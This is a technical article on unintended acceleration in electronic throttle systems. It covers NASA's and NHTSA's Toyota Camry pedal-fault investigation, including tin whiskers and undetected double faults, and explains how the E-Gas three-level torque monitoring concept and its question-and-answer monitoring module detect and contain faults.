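NASA got nearly the same number from its own map of the Camry's limits. About 7% of all voltage pairs lay in the part of the band that commands more than 35 degrees of throttle, about another 7% lay in the lower part that commands less, and the remaining 86% would set a trouble code. Unlike a single fault, an undetected double fault can produce any throttle opening, up to fully open.

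These percentages assume that faults spread the voltages evenly, but many real faults don't. A wire that breaks or touches another wire tends to send the signal to one of a few particular voltages. A common-cause failure, in which one cause makes two supposedly separate elements fail together, can move both signals by the same amount. The difference then stays at 0.8 volts, and the check doesn't detect the failure.

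In two experiments, NASA engineers shifted both signals together. In the first, they added up to 1,600 ohms of resistance to both pedal supply wires. Both voltages fell, and the software learned the lower value as the new released position. When the engineers removed the resistance, the voltages rose again, and the software treated the rise as a pressed pedal and opened the throttle by up to 10 degrees. In the second, they put a car in neutral and injected electrical noise at 500 cycles per second into both signals, and the engine rose to 5,000 revolutions per minute. They found no source inside the car strong enough to produce that noise, and no complaints or repair records that matched the supply fault.

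### What NASA tested on the Camry's pedal

NASA's team wanted to find out which double faults the comparison would miss. They plotted one pedal voltage against the other and marked the region that set no code, which they called the operational lane. It ran diagonally from low voltages, where the car idles, to high ones, where the throttle is fully open. The team then added resistances between the pedal's wires, on test benches and in cars, to see which combinations kept both voltages in the upper part of the lane.

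Whether a short between the two pedal signals went undetected depended heavily on the type of sensor. Camrys from model years 2002 to 2006 have potentiometers in the pedal, in which a contact slides along a resistive track. Later Camrys have Hall sensors, which measure a magnetic field and drive their output through an amplifier. The amplifier has a low internal resistance, so a short between the two signals barely moves them. To go undetected, a short had to be above 130 ohms in the Hall sensor pedal supplied by Denso and above 170 ohms in the one supplied by CTS. In the potentiometer pedal, which has a much higher internal resistance, it had to be above about 4,500 ohms.

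An undetected short can remain for years. If a second fault then connects the second signal to the 5-volt supply, both voltages rise together and can end up in the upper lane. NASA considered this the most plausible of the double faults it studied, because the two faults need not happen at the same time. The range check may not catch it either, because the fault code for a second signal stuck at the supply voltage applied only while the first signal was below about 3.4 volts, according to NASA's hardware appendix.

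Unless a first fault is already hidden, both signals have to fail within half a second of each other to escape detection. Otherwise, the first failure sets a fault code. Only one such combination escaped detection on all three pedal types: a short of 36 to 200 ohms from the first signal to the supply, together with a short of no more than about 34 ohms from the second signal to the supply. In the potentiometer pedal, the driver could also expose the faults by pressing the pedal more than about halfway, which moved the voltages out of the accepted range.

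Few wiring faults qualify. The pedal has six wires, so there are 21 possible simple faults: 6 breaks and 15 shorts between pairs of wires. For most of the double faults, each of the two faults had to be one of only 2 of those 21. If all 21 were equally likely and the two faults were independent, the chance that both would be suitable would be (2/21)², or about 0.9%, even before considering the resistances.

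### The whisker and the widened band

The tin whisker that NASA found in a complaint vehicle's pedal was 1.9 millimetres long and, by the team's calculation, about 1.7 thousandths of a millimetre thick. The engineers first measured a resistance of about 3.5 million ohms between the two signals, which is almost no connection. While they handled the pedal, the resistance fell to about 5,000 ohms and then settled near 240. They used 248 ohms for their tests.

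This was a potentiometer pedal, so the 248-ohm short should have been easy to detect. The resistances NASA measured imply that, ignoring the control unit's own input circuit, the signals would differ by about 0.1 volts with the pedal released instead of 0.8, which is far outside the accepted band. When the engineers introduced the short while the engine was running normally, the software detected it. It stored a code, turned on the warning lamp and limited the throttle, and pressing the brake closed the throttle completely.

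After the next restart, the protection partly failed. Once the software has detected a correlation fault, it widens the band of acceptable differences. The voltages caused by the whisker lay outside the normal band but inside the wide one, where even two equal voltages barely pass. If the driver pressed the pedal quickly, so that the signals passed through a default position in less than half a second, the car went into limp-home mode. If the driver pressed slowly, the car stayed out of limp-home mode, the throttle response was jumpy, the throttle could open fully, and pressing the brake no longer closed it.

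The warning signs could also disappear:

- After the third ignition and driving cycle, the lamp went out, although the code stayed in memory.
- If someone cleared the code or disconnected the battery, neither the code nor the lamp came back while the short remained.
- If the short formed while the car was off and the driver started it with the pedal partly pressed, the software never set a code.

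In every case, the driver could still control the car despite the faulty pedal, because releasing it closed the throttle and the brakes worked fully. NASA's main report puts the limit in limp-home mode at 15 degrees above idle, while the hardware appendix puts it at 12 degrees.

Among 831 complaints about Camrys, NHTSA found two with a confirmed short of this kind and two more that fit the description. All four drivers reported a dead spot at the top of the pedal's travel, followed by a jerk. NHTSA saw the throttle open by 10 to 15 degrees at the end of the dead spot. None of the four cases involved a crash or an injury. Each left a trouble code, and a dealer replaced the pedal.

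### The official conclusion

NHTSA cleared the electronics of causing the large throttle openings. It conceded that Toyota had adopted "an imperfect fail-safe strategy" for the resistive short, but saw no evidence of a real safety risk. NASA was more cautious. It wrote that failing to find proof did not mean the electronics could not cause such an event, and warned that cars driven with an active pedal fault might be vulnerable to a second fault.

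The main argument for the official conclusion is that if double faults had caused the complaints, workshops should have seen a great many pedal codes. Faults that miss one of the conditions for a dangerous double fault should be far more common than faults that meet them all, and most of them would store a code. But NASA counted only 348 relevant codes in the warranty records, compared with 540 complaints that electronics might have explained. NHTSA, counting more broadly, found 465 pedal codes among 3.4 million Camrys, or 14 per 100,000 cars. It also had readings from the control units of nearly 200 newer Toyotas whose owners had complained, and none showed the abnormal pedal voltages that a hidden short would produce.

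The argument is good but has gaps. Whiskers take time to grow, so warranty records can miss those that form after the warranty ends, which NASA put at about three years. The whisker tests also showed that a short could exist without a code if it formed while the car was off or if someone had cleared the memory. A count of codes is therefore a lower limit on the number of faulty pedals.

### The dispute over the pedal

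David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, had raised the possibility of a hidden double fault before NASA began its work. In February 2010 he told a congressional committee that he could connect the two pedal signals through a resistance, apply the supply voltage and make a Toyota's engine race without setting a fault code. NASA investigated his theory, and its tests confirmed the electrical part. Gilbert had shown that the comparison could miss such a fault, but NASA and NHTSA disagreed with him about what this implied and wanted evidence that the fault occurred in cars that had not been rewired.

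The whisker supplied half of that evidence after Gilbert's testimony, because it had connected the signals without anyone's help. The same pedal contained a second whisker, at least 1.5 millimetres long, growing from a 5-volt terminal next to the second signal's terminal. It had not touched anything, but if it had, it would have created the kind of short that Gilbert had made on purpose.

If the second whisker had reached the signal terminal and had a resistance of 240 ohms, the two signals would have settled at about 2.8 and 3.6 volts with the pedal released. The 0.8-volt difference would have been almost exactly the same as in a healthy pedal, and the first signal would have been close to the 3.0 volts that normally command full throttle. This is a rough estimate from the resistances NASA measured, and it ignores the control unit's input circuit and the released position the software had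 learned. The second whisker would also have carried about 5 milliamperes, roughly enough to melt one this thin, though NASA did not consider melting certain.

Both whiskers grew from tin plating in the same pedal, which weakens the assumption that the two faults are independent, because a pedal with one whisker is more likely to develop another. NASA also found whiskers in the other two potentiometer pedals it took apart, one of them from a salvage yard. Researchers at the University of Maryland separately reported tin whiskers in a Toyota pedal sensor in 2011 and criticised the use of tin plating in a part so important for safety. Safety Research and Strategies, a consultancy that had commissioned Gilbert's work and received money from lawyers suing carmakers, argued that the government had understated the importance of the whiskers.

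NHTSA had already answered both criticisms in its report. By then the agencies had identified two failures caused by whiskers, and Toyota had identified another two. NHTSA argued that such failures were rare, that all four drivers had noticed the fault, and that there was no example of the second short. The newer pedals were also better protected, since NASA judged the Denso design safe from whisker shorts and the CTS design kept the two signals physically apart. These replies address how often the fault happened. They don't defend the decision to plate the terminals with tin or to widen the band after detecting a fault, and the critics have the better case on those points.

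The agencies have the stronger evidence on what caused the crashes. In 2010 NHTSA inspected vehicles from 58 crashes that drivers had blamed on unintended acceleration. Where it could recover data, the recorders typically showed a pressed accelerator and either no braking or braking only in the last second or so. The accelerator reading proves little, because it comes from the same pedal sensors and a double fault would look like a pressed pedal. But the brake reading comes from a separate switch, so a short inside the accelerator pedal cannot explain why it showed no braking when the driver remembered pressing the brake.

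## E-Gas levels 1 and 2: limiting the torque an engine may produce

The E-Gas concept uses a second calculation to limit the engine's torque (its turning force) based on the driver's request. This guards against a software error that turns a lightly pressed pedal into a command for full throttle, which comparing two pedal sensors cannot catch. NASA looked for this kind of malfunction in the Camry's code.

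E-Gas divides the engine control unit's software into three levels. Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal and the other sensors, tests them for faults, and sets the throttle, fuel and ignition. Level 2 monitors level 1. It calculates the permissible torque, the largest engine torque it allows for the driver's current demand, and estimates the actual torque. If the actual torque stays above the permissible torque, level 2 cuts the fuel or restricts the throttle. Level 3 checks that the computer is executing level 2 correctly, partly by exchanging questions and answers with a separate monitoring chip.

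Suppliers worked with the five German carmakers on the common document, *Standardized E-Gas Monitoring Concept*, which has reached version 6.0. In the lecture *Sichere Software im Antriebsstrang* ("Safe Software in the Drivetrain"), Drenkhahn (2017), an engineer at the supplier Schaeffler, dates the document's first release to 2002 and explains the design largely by cost. Engineers in other fields usually put a controller and its monitor on different processors, but carmakers settled on a cheaper variant. They could do so because a car is usually safe when its engine stops. The driver can roll to the side of the road and brake, so the monitor only has to detect a dangerous fault reliably and be able to switch the engine off.

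### Level 1: from the pedal to a torque request

Many engine controllers first calculate how much torque to produce, then set the throttle, fuel and ignition. Saab's *Torque control, basic function*, a workshop description, shows the sequence in a production car. The control module converts the voltage of the first pedal sensor into a torque request. If cruise control is on, the module calculates the torque needed to hold the set speed and uses the higher of the two values. With the pedal released and cruise control off, the idle function requests enough torque to keep the engine running. The module then applies upper limits and takes the lowest value.

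Suppose the driver presses the pedal a quarter of the way down with the engine at 2,400 revolutions per minute, and the module converts this to a request for 80 newton metres (Nm). Cruise control, set to a lower speed, requests 60 Nm, so the module uses the larger request, 80 Nm. Traction control would allow 120 Nm and the engine can produce at most 170 Nm, so neither limit changes the request. Level 1 then calculates the air, fuel and ignition timing for 80 Nm and turns the throttle valve to the matching angle.

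Range checks, rationality tests and the comparison of the pedal sensors are also part of level 1, which needs sound inputs to run the engine. Each new engine function adds code to level 1 that could get the torque wrong. *A New Approach to Functional and Software Structure for Engine Management Systems*, a 1998 paper by Gerhardt, Hönninger and Bischof on Bosch's ME7 controller, lists several such functions, including warming up the catalyst, switching a direct-injection engine between two kinds of combustion, and controlling catalysts for nitrogen oxides.

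### Why level 2 compares torque

Early monitors for electronic throttles compared the positions of the pedal and the throttle valve. One arrangement did this with a second computer, which could take control of the engine's power from the first. In the Bosch patent *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a vehicle*, Bederna and Zeller put control and monitoring into a single microcomputer with three levels. They argued that fewer components would cost less and fail less often, and claimed reliability comparable to two computers. A German patent application had described a single computer with separate control and monitoring levels in 1994, eight years before the first E-Gas document.

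Level 2 in Bederna and Zeller's patent still compares positions, checking that the throttle is not open wider than the pedal position warrants. This comparison is valid only while the driver alone controls the engine, so the check is modified or turned off when cruise control, traction control or drag torque control is active. Drag torque control adds engine torque so that engine braking does not make the wheels slip.

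Pedal and throttle positions are also poor indicators of torque when the ignition timing changes. After a cold start, the software can heat the catalyst by igniting the mixture late, which sends more of the energy into the exhaust. If late ignition reduces the engine's torque to 60% of what the same air would normally give, the engine needs two-thirds more air to produce the original torque. The throttle opens although the pedal has not moved, so a check that compares their positions would report a fault in a healthy engine.

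Another Bosch patent, *Method and arrangement for controlling the drive unit of a motor vehicle* (US version 1996), compares torques instead. Its torque estimate includes the ignition timing, so the effects of the extra air and the late ignition cancel out. Turbocharging needs no special allowance either, because the estimate starts from the air the engine actually draws in.

### Calculating the two torques

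The method in the 1996 patent looks up the permissible torque in a stored table, using torque demand and engine speed. When several functions request torque at the same time, it uses the largest request. Traction control and gear changes only reduce torque, so level 2 can ignore them.

Level 2 has to estimate the actual torque because production cars rarely have a sensor for it. *Detection of Torque Security Problems Based on the Torsion of Side Shafts* (2023), from the University of Rostock, explains that such a sensor would have to survive heat, vibration, oil and dust, and that common ones are too expensive for the accuracy required. The 1996 patent calculates the torque from engine speed, load (how much air the engine is drawing in) and ignition timing, and preferably also from the number of cylinders firing. In simplified form,

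actual torque = M(speed, load) × e(ignition) × firing cylinders / all cylinders

where M is the torque at the best ignition timing and e is the fraction that remains at the actual timing. This is the torque that combustion produces. If level 2 compares torque at the clutch instead, it must also allow for friction and for equipment that the engine drives, such as the air conditioning.

At 2,400 revolutions per minute, the 2-litre engine from the air flow example drew in 19.7 grams of air per second, enough to burn about 1.34 grams of gasoline. That fuel releases about 58 kilowatts. If 35% of this becomes mechanical work, the engine produces about 20 kilowatts, which is 80 Nm of torque at that speed.

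Level 2 reports a fault if

actual torque > demanded torque + tolerance, without a break for longer than T

where T is the delay. The right-hand side is the permissible torque. In the patent, the stored table already includes the tolerance.

### A healthy engine and a software error

Suppose, for illustration, that the tolerance is 30 Nm and the delay is 0.3 seconds. With the pedal a quarter of the way down, the demand is 80 Nm and the permissible torque is 110 Nm. An engine working correctly produces 80 Nm. Even if level 2 overestimates this by 10%, it calculates 88 Nm and takes no action.

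Now suppose that an error in level 1 replaces the stored request of 80 Nm with 160. Level 1 opens the throttle until about 39 grams of air per second flow into the engine. All the sensors are right, and the two pedal signals agree. But level 2 has calculated its limit separately from the pedal position, so the limit stays at 110 Nm. If the torque rises evenly over 0.2 seconds, the result is as follows:

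| Time since the error | Permissible torque | Estimated actual torque | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 110 Nm | 80 Nm | no action |
| 0.075 s | 110 Nm | 110 Nm | timer starts |
| 0.2 s | 110 Nm | 160 Nm | timer at 0.125 s |
| 0.375 s | 110 Nm | 160 Nm | reports a fault |

By then, a 1,400-kilogram car in third gear would be going about 1 km/h faster than the driver intended. Level 2 can then cut the fuel to some or all cylinders, limit the throttle opening, or switch off the throttle motor's current so that the springs return the valve.

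This works only if level 2 gets the driver's demand independently. In one version of the 1996 patent, level 2 derives the permissible torque from the request calculated by level 1. The same error would then raise the limit to 190 Nm, and 160 Nm would pass. Level 2 would check only whether the engine produces what level 1 requests. In the patent's preferred version, level 1 uses one pedal sensor and the permissible torque is derived from the other, so a wrong request in level 1 does not change the limit.

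The delay prevents false alarms from brief errors in the estimate. When the driver releases the pedal, the demand drops immediately, but the air already in the manifold keeps the torque up for a moment. In the patent, the permissible torque therefore also falls with a delay.

A timer that restarts after every interruption can miss an intermittent error, as with the loose contact in the pedal circuit. *Torque monitoring device*, another patent, describes a device that adds up the torque differences instead. While the difference is inside a dead zone, the device subtracts the zone's upper limit at each step, so the sum falls. The width of the dead zone depends on how the vehicle or engine is operating.

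If a check adds up the torque error every 50 milliseconds, does not add errors of up to 30 Nm, and reports a fault when the sum passes 300 Nm, an error of 80 Nm triggers a fault at the fourth step, after 0.2 seconds. An error of 40 Nm takes 0.4 seconds. If the 80 Nm error disappears at every third step, the sum still passes the threshold after 0.35 seconds, whereas a 0.3-second timer that resets each time the error disappears would never finish.

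### The conflict at idle

Too much torque is especially dangerous at idle. At higher speeds, according to the 1996 patent, a driver who notices the extra power can release the pedal, but at idle the pedal is already released. One version of the invention runs the check only at idle.

The limit is also hardest to choose at idle. When the air-conditioning compressor switches on or the driver turns the steering wheel, the load on the engine suddenly rises, and the idle control must add torque to keep it from stalling. Streib's *Method and arrangement for controlling a drive unit of a motor vehicle*, a Bosch patent with a US application from 1999, notes that a limit high enough for these loads could let a fault accelerate the car.

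Suppose an engine needs 15 Nm to idle and another 25 Nm when the compressor and the steering pump are both running. A permanent limit of 55 Nm allows for that, but it would also let a fault add 40 Nm when neither is running. In first gear, this would accelerate the 1,400-kilogram car at about 1.3 metres per second squared. A limit of 30 Nm would reduce the acceleration to about 0.5, but the engine might stall whenever the compressor came on.

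Streib raises the limit only while the engine is slowing down and for a set time afterwards, for example 200 to 500 milliseconds. The idle control can then add torque without triggering a fault. When the engine speed is steady or rising, the lower limit applies. This is a sensible compromise because an engine that is losing speed is normally not accelerating the car.

### A simple check in one direction

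Level 2 is practical mainly because it is much simpler than level 1. The program in the 1996 patent reads the inputs, looks up the limit, waits if the limit has just fallen, estimates the torque, compares it with the limit and reacts if necessary. Engineers can review and test a program like this far more thoroughly than the software of a whole engine controller. A full copy of level 1 could contain the same mistakes as the original. Independently written software of the same size would have as many opportunities for new mistakes, and harmless differences between its calculations and those of level 1 could stop the engine. A simple model is less accurate, however, so it needs a wider tolerance.

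Level 2 also has to keep working when level 1 fails. Experts examined Toyota's source code in a lawsuit over a fatal accident in a Camry. According to Drenkhahn's summary, they considered it likely that corrupted memory had stopped the task that both calculated the throttle angle and triggered the fail-safe reactions. The throttle would then have stayed open, with nothing to close it. This is a reconstruction, and NASA had found no such failure path in its own search. Even so, putting both jobs in one task was a poor design, because a single failure could disable both.

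The other simplification is that level 2 checks only for too much torque. An engine may produce less than the driver demands for many good reasons, such as a gear change, a slipping wheel or overheating, and a check in both directions would have to allow for all of them. The E-Gas design avoids this complexity, but level 2 therefore does not detect a loss of power. Drenkhahn calls a failed engine "mostly" controllable, which is fair, but a driver who loses power while overtaking or crossing a railway line may be in serious danger.

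### What level 2 misses

If a software error in level 1 replaces the 80 Nm request with zero, the car slows down and the driver notices. Level 2 does not report a fault because the torque stays within the permitted limit.

Errors within the tolerance also pass the check. In the example, level 1 could produce 105 Nm instead of 80 Nm for as long as the error lasted. In third gear, the extra 25 Nm would at first increase the car's speed by about 1 km/h every second. Most drivers would ease off the pedal without thinking about it, which is why a wide tolerance is more acceptable while driving than at idle.

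A wrong pedal reading is more serious if both levels use it. Suppose a double fault shifts both pedal signals together, so that they indicate three-quarters of full travel when the pedal is only a quarter of the way down. Level 1 requests 160 Nm, level 2 permits 190 Nm, and the engine produces 160 Nm. Both levels calculate correctly from the wrong reading. Level 2 cannot make up for weaknesses in the pedal comparison, because its limit and level 1's request both depend on the pedal reading.

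Giving each level its own pedal sensor helps with single faults. If only level 1's sensor reads too high, the limit stays at 110 Nm and level 2 stops the engine from exceeding it. If only level 2's sensor reads too high, the car drives normally, but the limit is too high for level 2 to catch a later error in level 1. The control unit still has to compare the two sensors to find this fault.

The torque estimate can be wrong in the same way. If the air flow meter reads half the true value, level 2 may calculate 80 Nm when the engine is producing 160. Level 1's rationality test on the meter therefore also protects level 2. In one version of the 1996 patent, the computer that controls the engine also calculates the actual torque and sends the result to the monitoring computer. This saves wiring, but an error in the controlling computer could change both the torque and the estimate used to check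 it.

*Verfahren und Vorrichtung zur Überwachung einer Motorsteuereinheit* ("Method and Device for Monitoring an Engine Control Unit"), a later Bosch patent application by Kettenacker and Pitzal, describes estimating the torque from the parameters that control fuel injection. This can catch a software error that calls for too much fuel. A leaking injector would not necessarily change those parameters, so an estimate based on them alone could miss the extra torque.

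### Hybrid and electric drives

According to Drenkhahn, engineers can apply the E-Gas concept to electric motors, but the hazards he lists for an electric drive include not only unwanted acceleration but also unwanted braking, acceleration in the wrong direction, and torque that is too small or too late. An electric motor can produce negative torque, which brakes a car that is moving forwards. If a sign error turns a demand for +50 Nm into −50 Nm, the actual torque is far below any positive limit, so the one-sided check passes. Electric drives therefore usually report a fault when the estimated torque differs too much from the demand in either direction.

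In a hybrid, the engine can correctly produce more torque than the driver demands. For example, it might deliver 120 Nm while the electric motor absorbs 40 Nm to charge the battery, leaving the 80 Nm the driver wants. An E-Gas check on the engine alone, with a limit of 110 Nm, would report a fault. *Functional Safety for Hybrid and Electric Vehicles* (2012) discusses how hybrid drives affect established torque monitoring.

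*Method for Simplifying Torque Monitoring, in Particular for Hybrid Drives* (Seel, Hagman and colleagues, 2009) describes a vehicle control unit that continuously compares the permissible torque with the torques it requests from the individual drives. This can catch a mistake in the requests before the engine and motor carry them out. But a drive can still produce the wrong torque when the request is correct, so some hybrids also have a separate monitor for each drive.

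Moure and Kersting (2013), in *Development and Comparison of Monitoring Functions for Electric Vehicles*, compared several monitoring strategies to find the most suitable one. They used analysis and simulation to identify how the motors, the inverters (which supply the motors with alternating current) and the central drive controller could fail, and then tested the strategies on a vehicle. Electric cars need a good deal of safety work. The US Department of Transportation (DOT) derived 7 safety goals and 202 requirements for their accelerator controls, fewer than in its study of hybrid cars.

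Estimating an electric motor's torque is easy at high speed, because the electrical power, minus losses, must equal the mechanical power:

torque = (electrical power − losses) / angular speed

If the power calculation is uncertain by 300 watts, the torque is uncertain by only 1 Nm at 300 radians per second, or about 2,900 revolutions per minute. At 2 radians per second, when the car is beginning to move, the same uncertainty is 150 Nm. Some designs therefore calculate torque from the motor current and rotor position at low speed and from power at high speed.

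The method is thus weakest when a car pulls away, which is a dangerous time for a fault. Electric motors usually have a permanent mechanical connection to the wheels, so an inverter fault can move a parked car towards someone standing in front of it. The Rostock paper reports the highest ISO 26262 safety grade, D, for unintended movement from standstill, while a conventional engine's control unit typically has grade B.

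*Detection of Torque Security Problems Based on the Torsion of Side Shafts* proposes measuring how far the shaft between motor and wheel twists. A position sensor in the motor gives the angle at one end, and the anti-lock brakes' wheel speed sensor gives the angle at the other. Multiplying the twist by the shaft's stiffness gives the torque. The software compares this with the expected torque, calculated from the torque requested of the motor minus the part that accelerates the motor itself.

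The wheel sensor limits the accuracy at standstill. Even a modern one with 384 steps per revolution reports a change only every 0.0164 radians, or about 5 millimetres of tyre movement. For a shaft with an illustrative stiffness of 8,000 Nm per radian, one step corresponds to about 130 Nm of torque. The Rostock researchers therefore calculate worst-case torque limits that allow a decision at the first step after the wheel starts to turn. They tested the method in healthy and faulty pull-aways on a bench with a real side shaft and a simulated wheel, so it remains unproven with real tyres on a road.

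## E-Gas level 3: checking the computer that does the checking

Levels 1 and 2 of an E-Gas system run on the same processor, so a single hardware fault can raise the engine's torque and stop level 2 from detecting the increase. Level 3 guards against this with a separate and much simpler chip, the monitoring module. It sends the processor questions, compares the answers with stored ones, and can switch off the throttle and fuel without relying on the processor.

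One fault can defeat both levels. Suppose the processor's multiplier goes wrong. Computers store whole numbers as sums of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and this multiplier always leaves out the 128. A result of 80 is still right, because 80 is 64 + 16, but a result of 170 becomes 42.

Both levels use the multiplier to estimate the engine's torque, and level 1 opens the throttle further whenever the estimate is below the driver's request. A driver who requests 130 Nm gets the engine's maximum of 170 Nm, because the estimate can never reach 130. If the driver eases off to 60 Nm, the throttle stays open because level 1 estimates only 42 Nm. Level 2 permits only 90 Nm, so it should now cut the fuel, but it also estimates 42 Nm and takes no action.

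AUTOSAR (2022) specifies a self-test for processor cores but warns that a core may fail to report a defect in its own arithmetic unit, because that same core has to process the report. The self-test can also miss faults that come and go.

### What a watchdog timer misses

A watchdog timer is a counter that restarts the processor when it runs out. The program has to reset the timer regularly, say every 50 milliseconds. If the program hangs, the resets stop and the processor restarts.

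In the multiplier example, the program never hangs. It reads the pedal, multiplies, compares the torques and resets the timer on schedule, so the watchdog does not act.

A sequence check is stricter. Each step of level 2 contributes a number to a running calculation, and the monitoring module checks the final result, which is wrong if the processor skips a step or runs the steps out of order. The faulty multiplier passes this check too, because every step still runs in order. *Method and device for controlling a vehicle drive unit*, a Bosch patent, is intended to close this gap in an earlier three-level design, in which level 2 could run all its steps and still calculate the wrong amounts.

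Running level 2 on test data exposes the fault. Suppose the data describe an engine producing 160 Nm when the permissible torque is 110 Nm. The correct result is an excess of 50 Nm, but the faulty multiplier turns 160 into 32, so the processor calculates −78 Nm.

### The exchange of questions and answers

Details differ between manufacturers, but a typical exchange has these steps:

1. The module chooses a question number and sends it to the processor over a serial link.
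2. The processor looks up the test data for that number, such as a pedal position, an engine speed, an air flow and an ignition timing. In some designs, the module sends the data itself.
3. The processor runs the level 2 calculation on the test data and combines the result with the numbers from the sequence check.
4. It sends the combined answer back to the module.
5. The module compares the answer with the stored one and checks when it arrived.
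6. The module raises an error counter after a wrong or badly timed answer and lowers it after a good one. If the counter reaches a limit, the module switches off the engine's output stages, the circuits that drive the throttle motor, injectors and ignition.

*Monitoring computer in a control device* (Jacobi and Bohm, 2015), a patent of the supplier Conti Temic, describes a module that picks the questions with a shift register, which produces a random-looking sequence. A 4-bit register of this kind goes through 15 numbers before it repeats, so if a fault makes the processor send the same answer every time, that answer is right for only one question in 15.

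The module also rejects answers that arrive too early, whereas a simple watchdog would accept an early reset. Engineers can set the deadline anywhere from 1 to 255 milliseconds and define a closed period before it, in which even a correct answer counts as an error. With a deadline of 20 milliseconds and a closed period of 12, an answer after 5 milliseconds shows that something is wrong with the program's timing.

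Answers can also be late for a harmless reason, such as other data using the serial link. AUTOSAR requires that the monitoring software get access to the link within a limited time, so that heavy traffic doesn't make the module stop a healthy engine.

In Jacobi and Bohm's example, the error counter goes up by two for a wrong answer and down by one for a correct one. If the module sends a question every 20 milliseconds and acts at a count of 5, it acts after three wrong answers in a row, within 60 milliseconds of a permanent fault. The patent gives about 60 milliseconds as a typical reaction time. After an isolated wrong answer, two correct answers bring the count back to zero.

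A wrong answer raises the counter by two and a right answer lowers it by one, so the counter tends to rise if a fault spoils more than one answer in three. With equal steps, the fault would have to spoil more than half. Even with unequal steps, the counter can take a long time to reach its limit. The faulty multiplier, for example, gives the right answer to any question whose results stay below 128. If only a quarter of the questions involve larger results, four answers raise the counter by two and lower it by three on average.

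Designers can solve this by building every answer from several calculations, so that one wrong result makes the whole answer wrong. The processor then has to collect and merge the partial answers, and Jacobi and Bohm warn that merging them can introduce errors. Their module has two independent monitoring units instead. One tests level 2's memory and program sequence. The other tests the processor's instructions and the converter that turns sensor voltages into numbers. Each unit has its own questions, time limits and error counter.

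### Triggering level 2 on purpose

Level 2 could calculate torque correctly and still fail to report a real excess, for instance because its fault counter is stuck. The Bosch patent also describes a test of the whole alarm. While the driver's foot is off the pedal, the module sends a test signal, for example every 200 milliseconds. Level 2 then replaces its readings of engine load and ignition timing with test values that imply a high torque. Because the permissible torque at idle is low, level 2 should detect an excess, count it up to the limit and report a fault to the module. If the module receives no report, it treats level 2 as faulty.

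Cruise control complicates this test, because the driver's foot is off the pedal but the engine may legitimately produce a lot of torque. Level 2 raises its limit while cruise control is active, so the test values may not exceed it. The module therefore keeps the test signal on if the expected fault report doesn't arrive. After a few more program cycles, level 2 ignores the cruise control and uses the limit for a released pedal. The module switches off the output stages or restricts the engine's power only if level 2 still reports no fault.

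During the test, level 2 does not monitor the real torque. According to the patent, the fault counter should reach its limit in two or three program cycles. If a cycle takes 10 milliseconds, level 2 misses a real fault for up to 30 milliseconds at a time. That is acceptable because a car's speed hardly changes in that time. The patent also describes a version that alternates between real and test data.

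### Testing the module and the shut-off paths

The monitoring module can fail too. If it accepted every answer, the engine would run normally, and no one would find out until the processor failed as well. The processor can test for this by sending a wrong answer on purpose and then reading the module's error counter. If the counter does not rise, the module is not checking the answers. This test must not stop the engine, which is another reason for the module to count errors instead of reacting to the first.

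Operation CHARM's *Electronic Control Unit Monitoring*, reposted from a 2002 Porsche service manual, describes a production system that continuously checks the module's error counter. If the count is wrong, the control unit restarts and runs no engine functions until the check succeeds.

The module needs its own shut-off path because Level 2's shut-off commands come from the processor that may have failed. In the Bosch patent, a line from the module acts directly on the output stages for air, fuel and ignition. Jacobi and Bohm give their module two output lines that normally have opposite voltage levels. If the chip breaks down, both lines will probably go to the same level, which also switches the output stages off.

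A broken shut-off path has no effect on normal driving. For example, a transistor that can no longer interrupt the current still supplies the throttle motor as well as a working one. Suppose such a fault occurs once in 10 million hours of operation and a car runs for 8,000 hours in its life. Without any test, the path has, on average, a 1 in 2,500 chance of being broken when the module needs it. If the control unit tests the path at the start of every half-hour drive, the chance falls to 1 in 40 million.

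The E-Gas guidelines listed in *E-gas Monitoring Concept* require a test of the redundant shut-off paths in every driving cycle, the period from starting the engine to stopping it. The engineer nvdungx, in *EGAS Architecture Concept*, interprets this as a test each time the control unit powers up. The Porsche manual describes a test during start-up. If the module cannot switch off the output stages, the control unit restarts and the engine functions stay off. A full test while driving would interrupt the engine's power, and testing each shut-off path separately would be hard if both were active.

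In a start-up test, the module might switch off the throttle's output stage before the processor commands the throttle to open. If the throttle sensors show any movement, the shut-off has failed. The processor then repeats the test with its own shut-off path. Jacobi and Bohm suspend the closed period for early answers during this phase, so that the tests finish quickly and do not delay the driver.

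The guidelines also require the shut-off paths to work when the supply voltage drifts. A bad power supply could disturb the processor and the monitoring module together, even if they are on separate chips. The guidelines call for the module to be robust and, like level 2, simple, and suggest building it as a purpose-made chip.

Level 3 also includes memory tests, since a wrong value in memory can disable level 2 even if the processor calculates correctly. The Porsche control unit tests its whole program memory after the engine stops, when there is time. If it finds an error, it repeats the test at the next start and lets the engine run only if the second test passes. While the car is driving, it keeps testing the part of memory that contains the function monitoring.

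### Lockstep and separate cores

A lockstep processor has two identical cores that run the same program, usually with one core a few clock cycles behind the other. A circuit on the chip compares their outputs and signals an error as soon as they differ. Because of the delay, a brief disturbance, such as a dip in voltage, hits the cores at different points in the program and is less likely to cause the same error in both.

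In the multiplier example, a lockstep processor would detect the fault at the first result that should have contained 128, within millionths of a second. It would also catch a fault that lasted for only one calculation, which test questions would almost certainly miss. However, lockstep requires a second core that adds no computing power.

But lockstep does not detect software errors. If a mistake in level 1 turns a request for 80 Nm into 160 Nm, both cores calculate 160 Nm and their outputs match. Carmakers with lockstep processors still need something like level 2's torque limit.

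An older Bosch proposal would have given up that protection. Bederna (2005), in *Method and device for monitoring a computing element in a motor vehicle*, argued that level 2 becomes less effective as engines gain functions. Level 2 needs separate input signals, which may mean extra sensors, and its tolerance has to cover effects such as relearning the pedal's end positions. Bederna suggested running selected parts of level 1 on test data and comparing the answers bit for bit. This tests the processor with the calculations that control the engine, and engineers do not have to write a new monitor for every new function.

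Bederna's method deliberately covers only hardware faults. Engineers have to find software errors during development by checking each other's work and comparing the results with a simulation. Relying on this is optimistic for a program as large as an engine controller's. If an error gets through development, the car has no independent torque limit to contain it. The test questions may not catch the error either, because engineers who generate the stored answers with the faulty program will store faulty answers.

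Carmakers can also run levels 1 and 2 on separate cores if the chip has several. Texas Instruments (2023), in a safety manual for its microcontrollers, calls E-Gas a well-trusted architecture that can be used in systems other than engines if it fits their timing and environment. For another family of chips, which has two kinds of processing unit, Texas Instruments puts level 1 on one kind and level 2 on the other, and leaves level 3 to an external monitor. If the multiplier in level 1's unit then failed, level 2 would still calculate 170 Nm and could cut the fuel.

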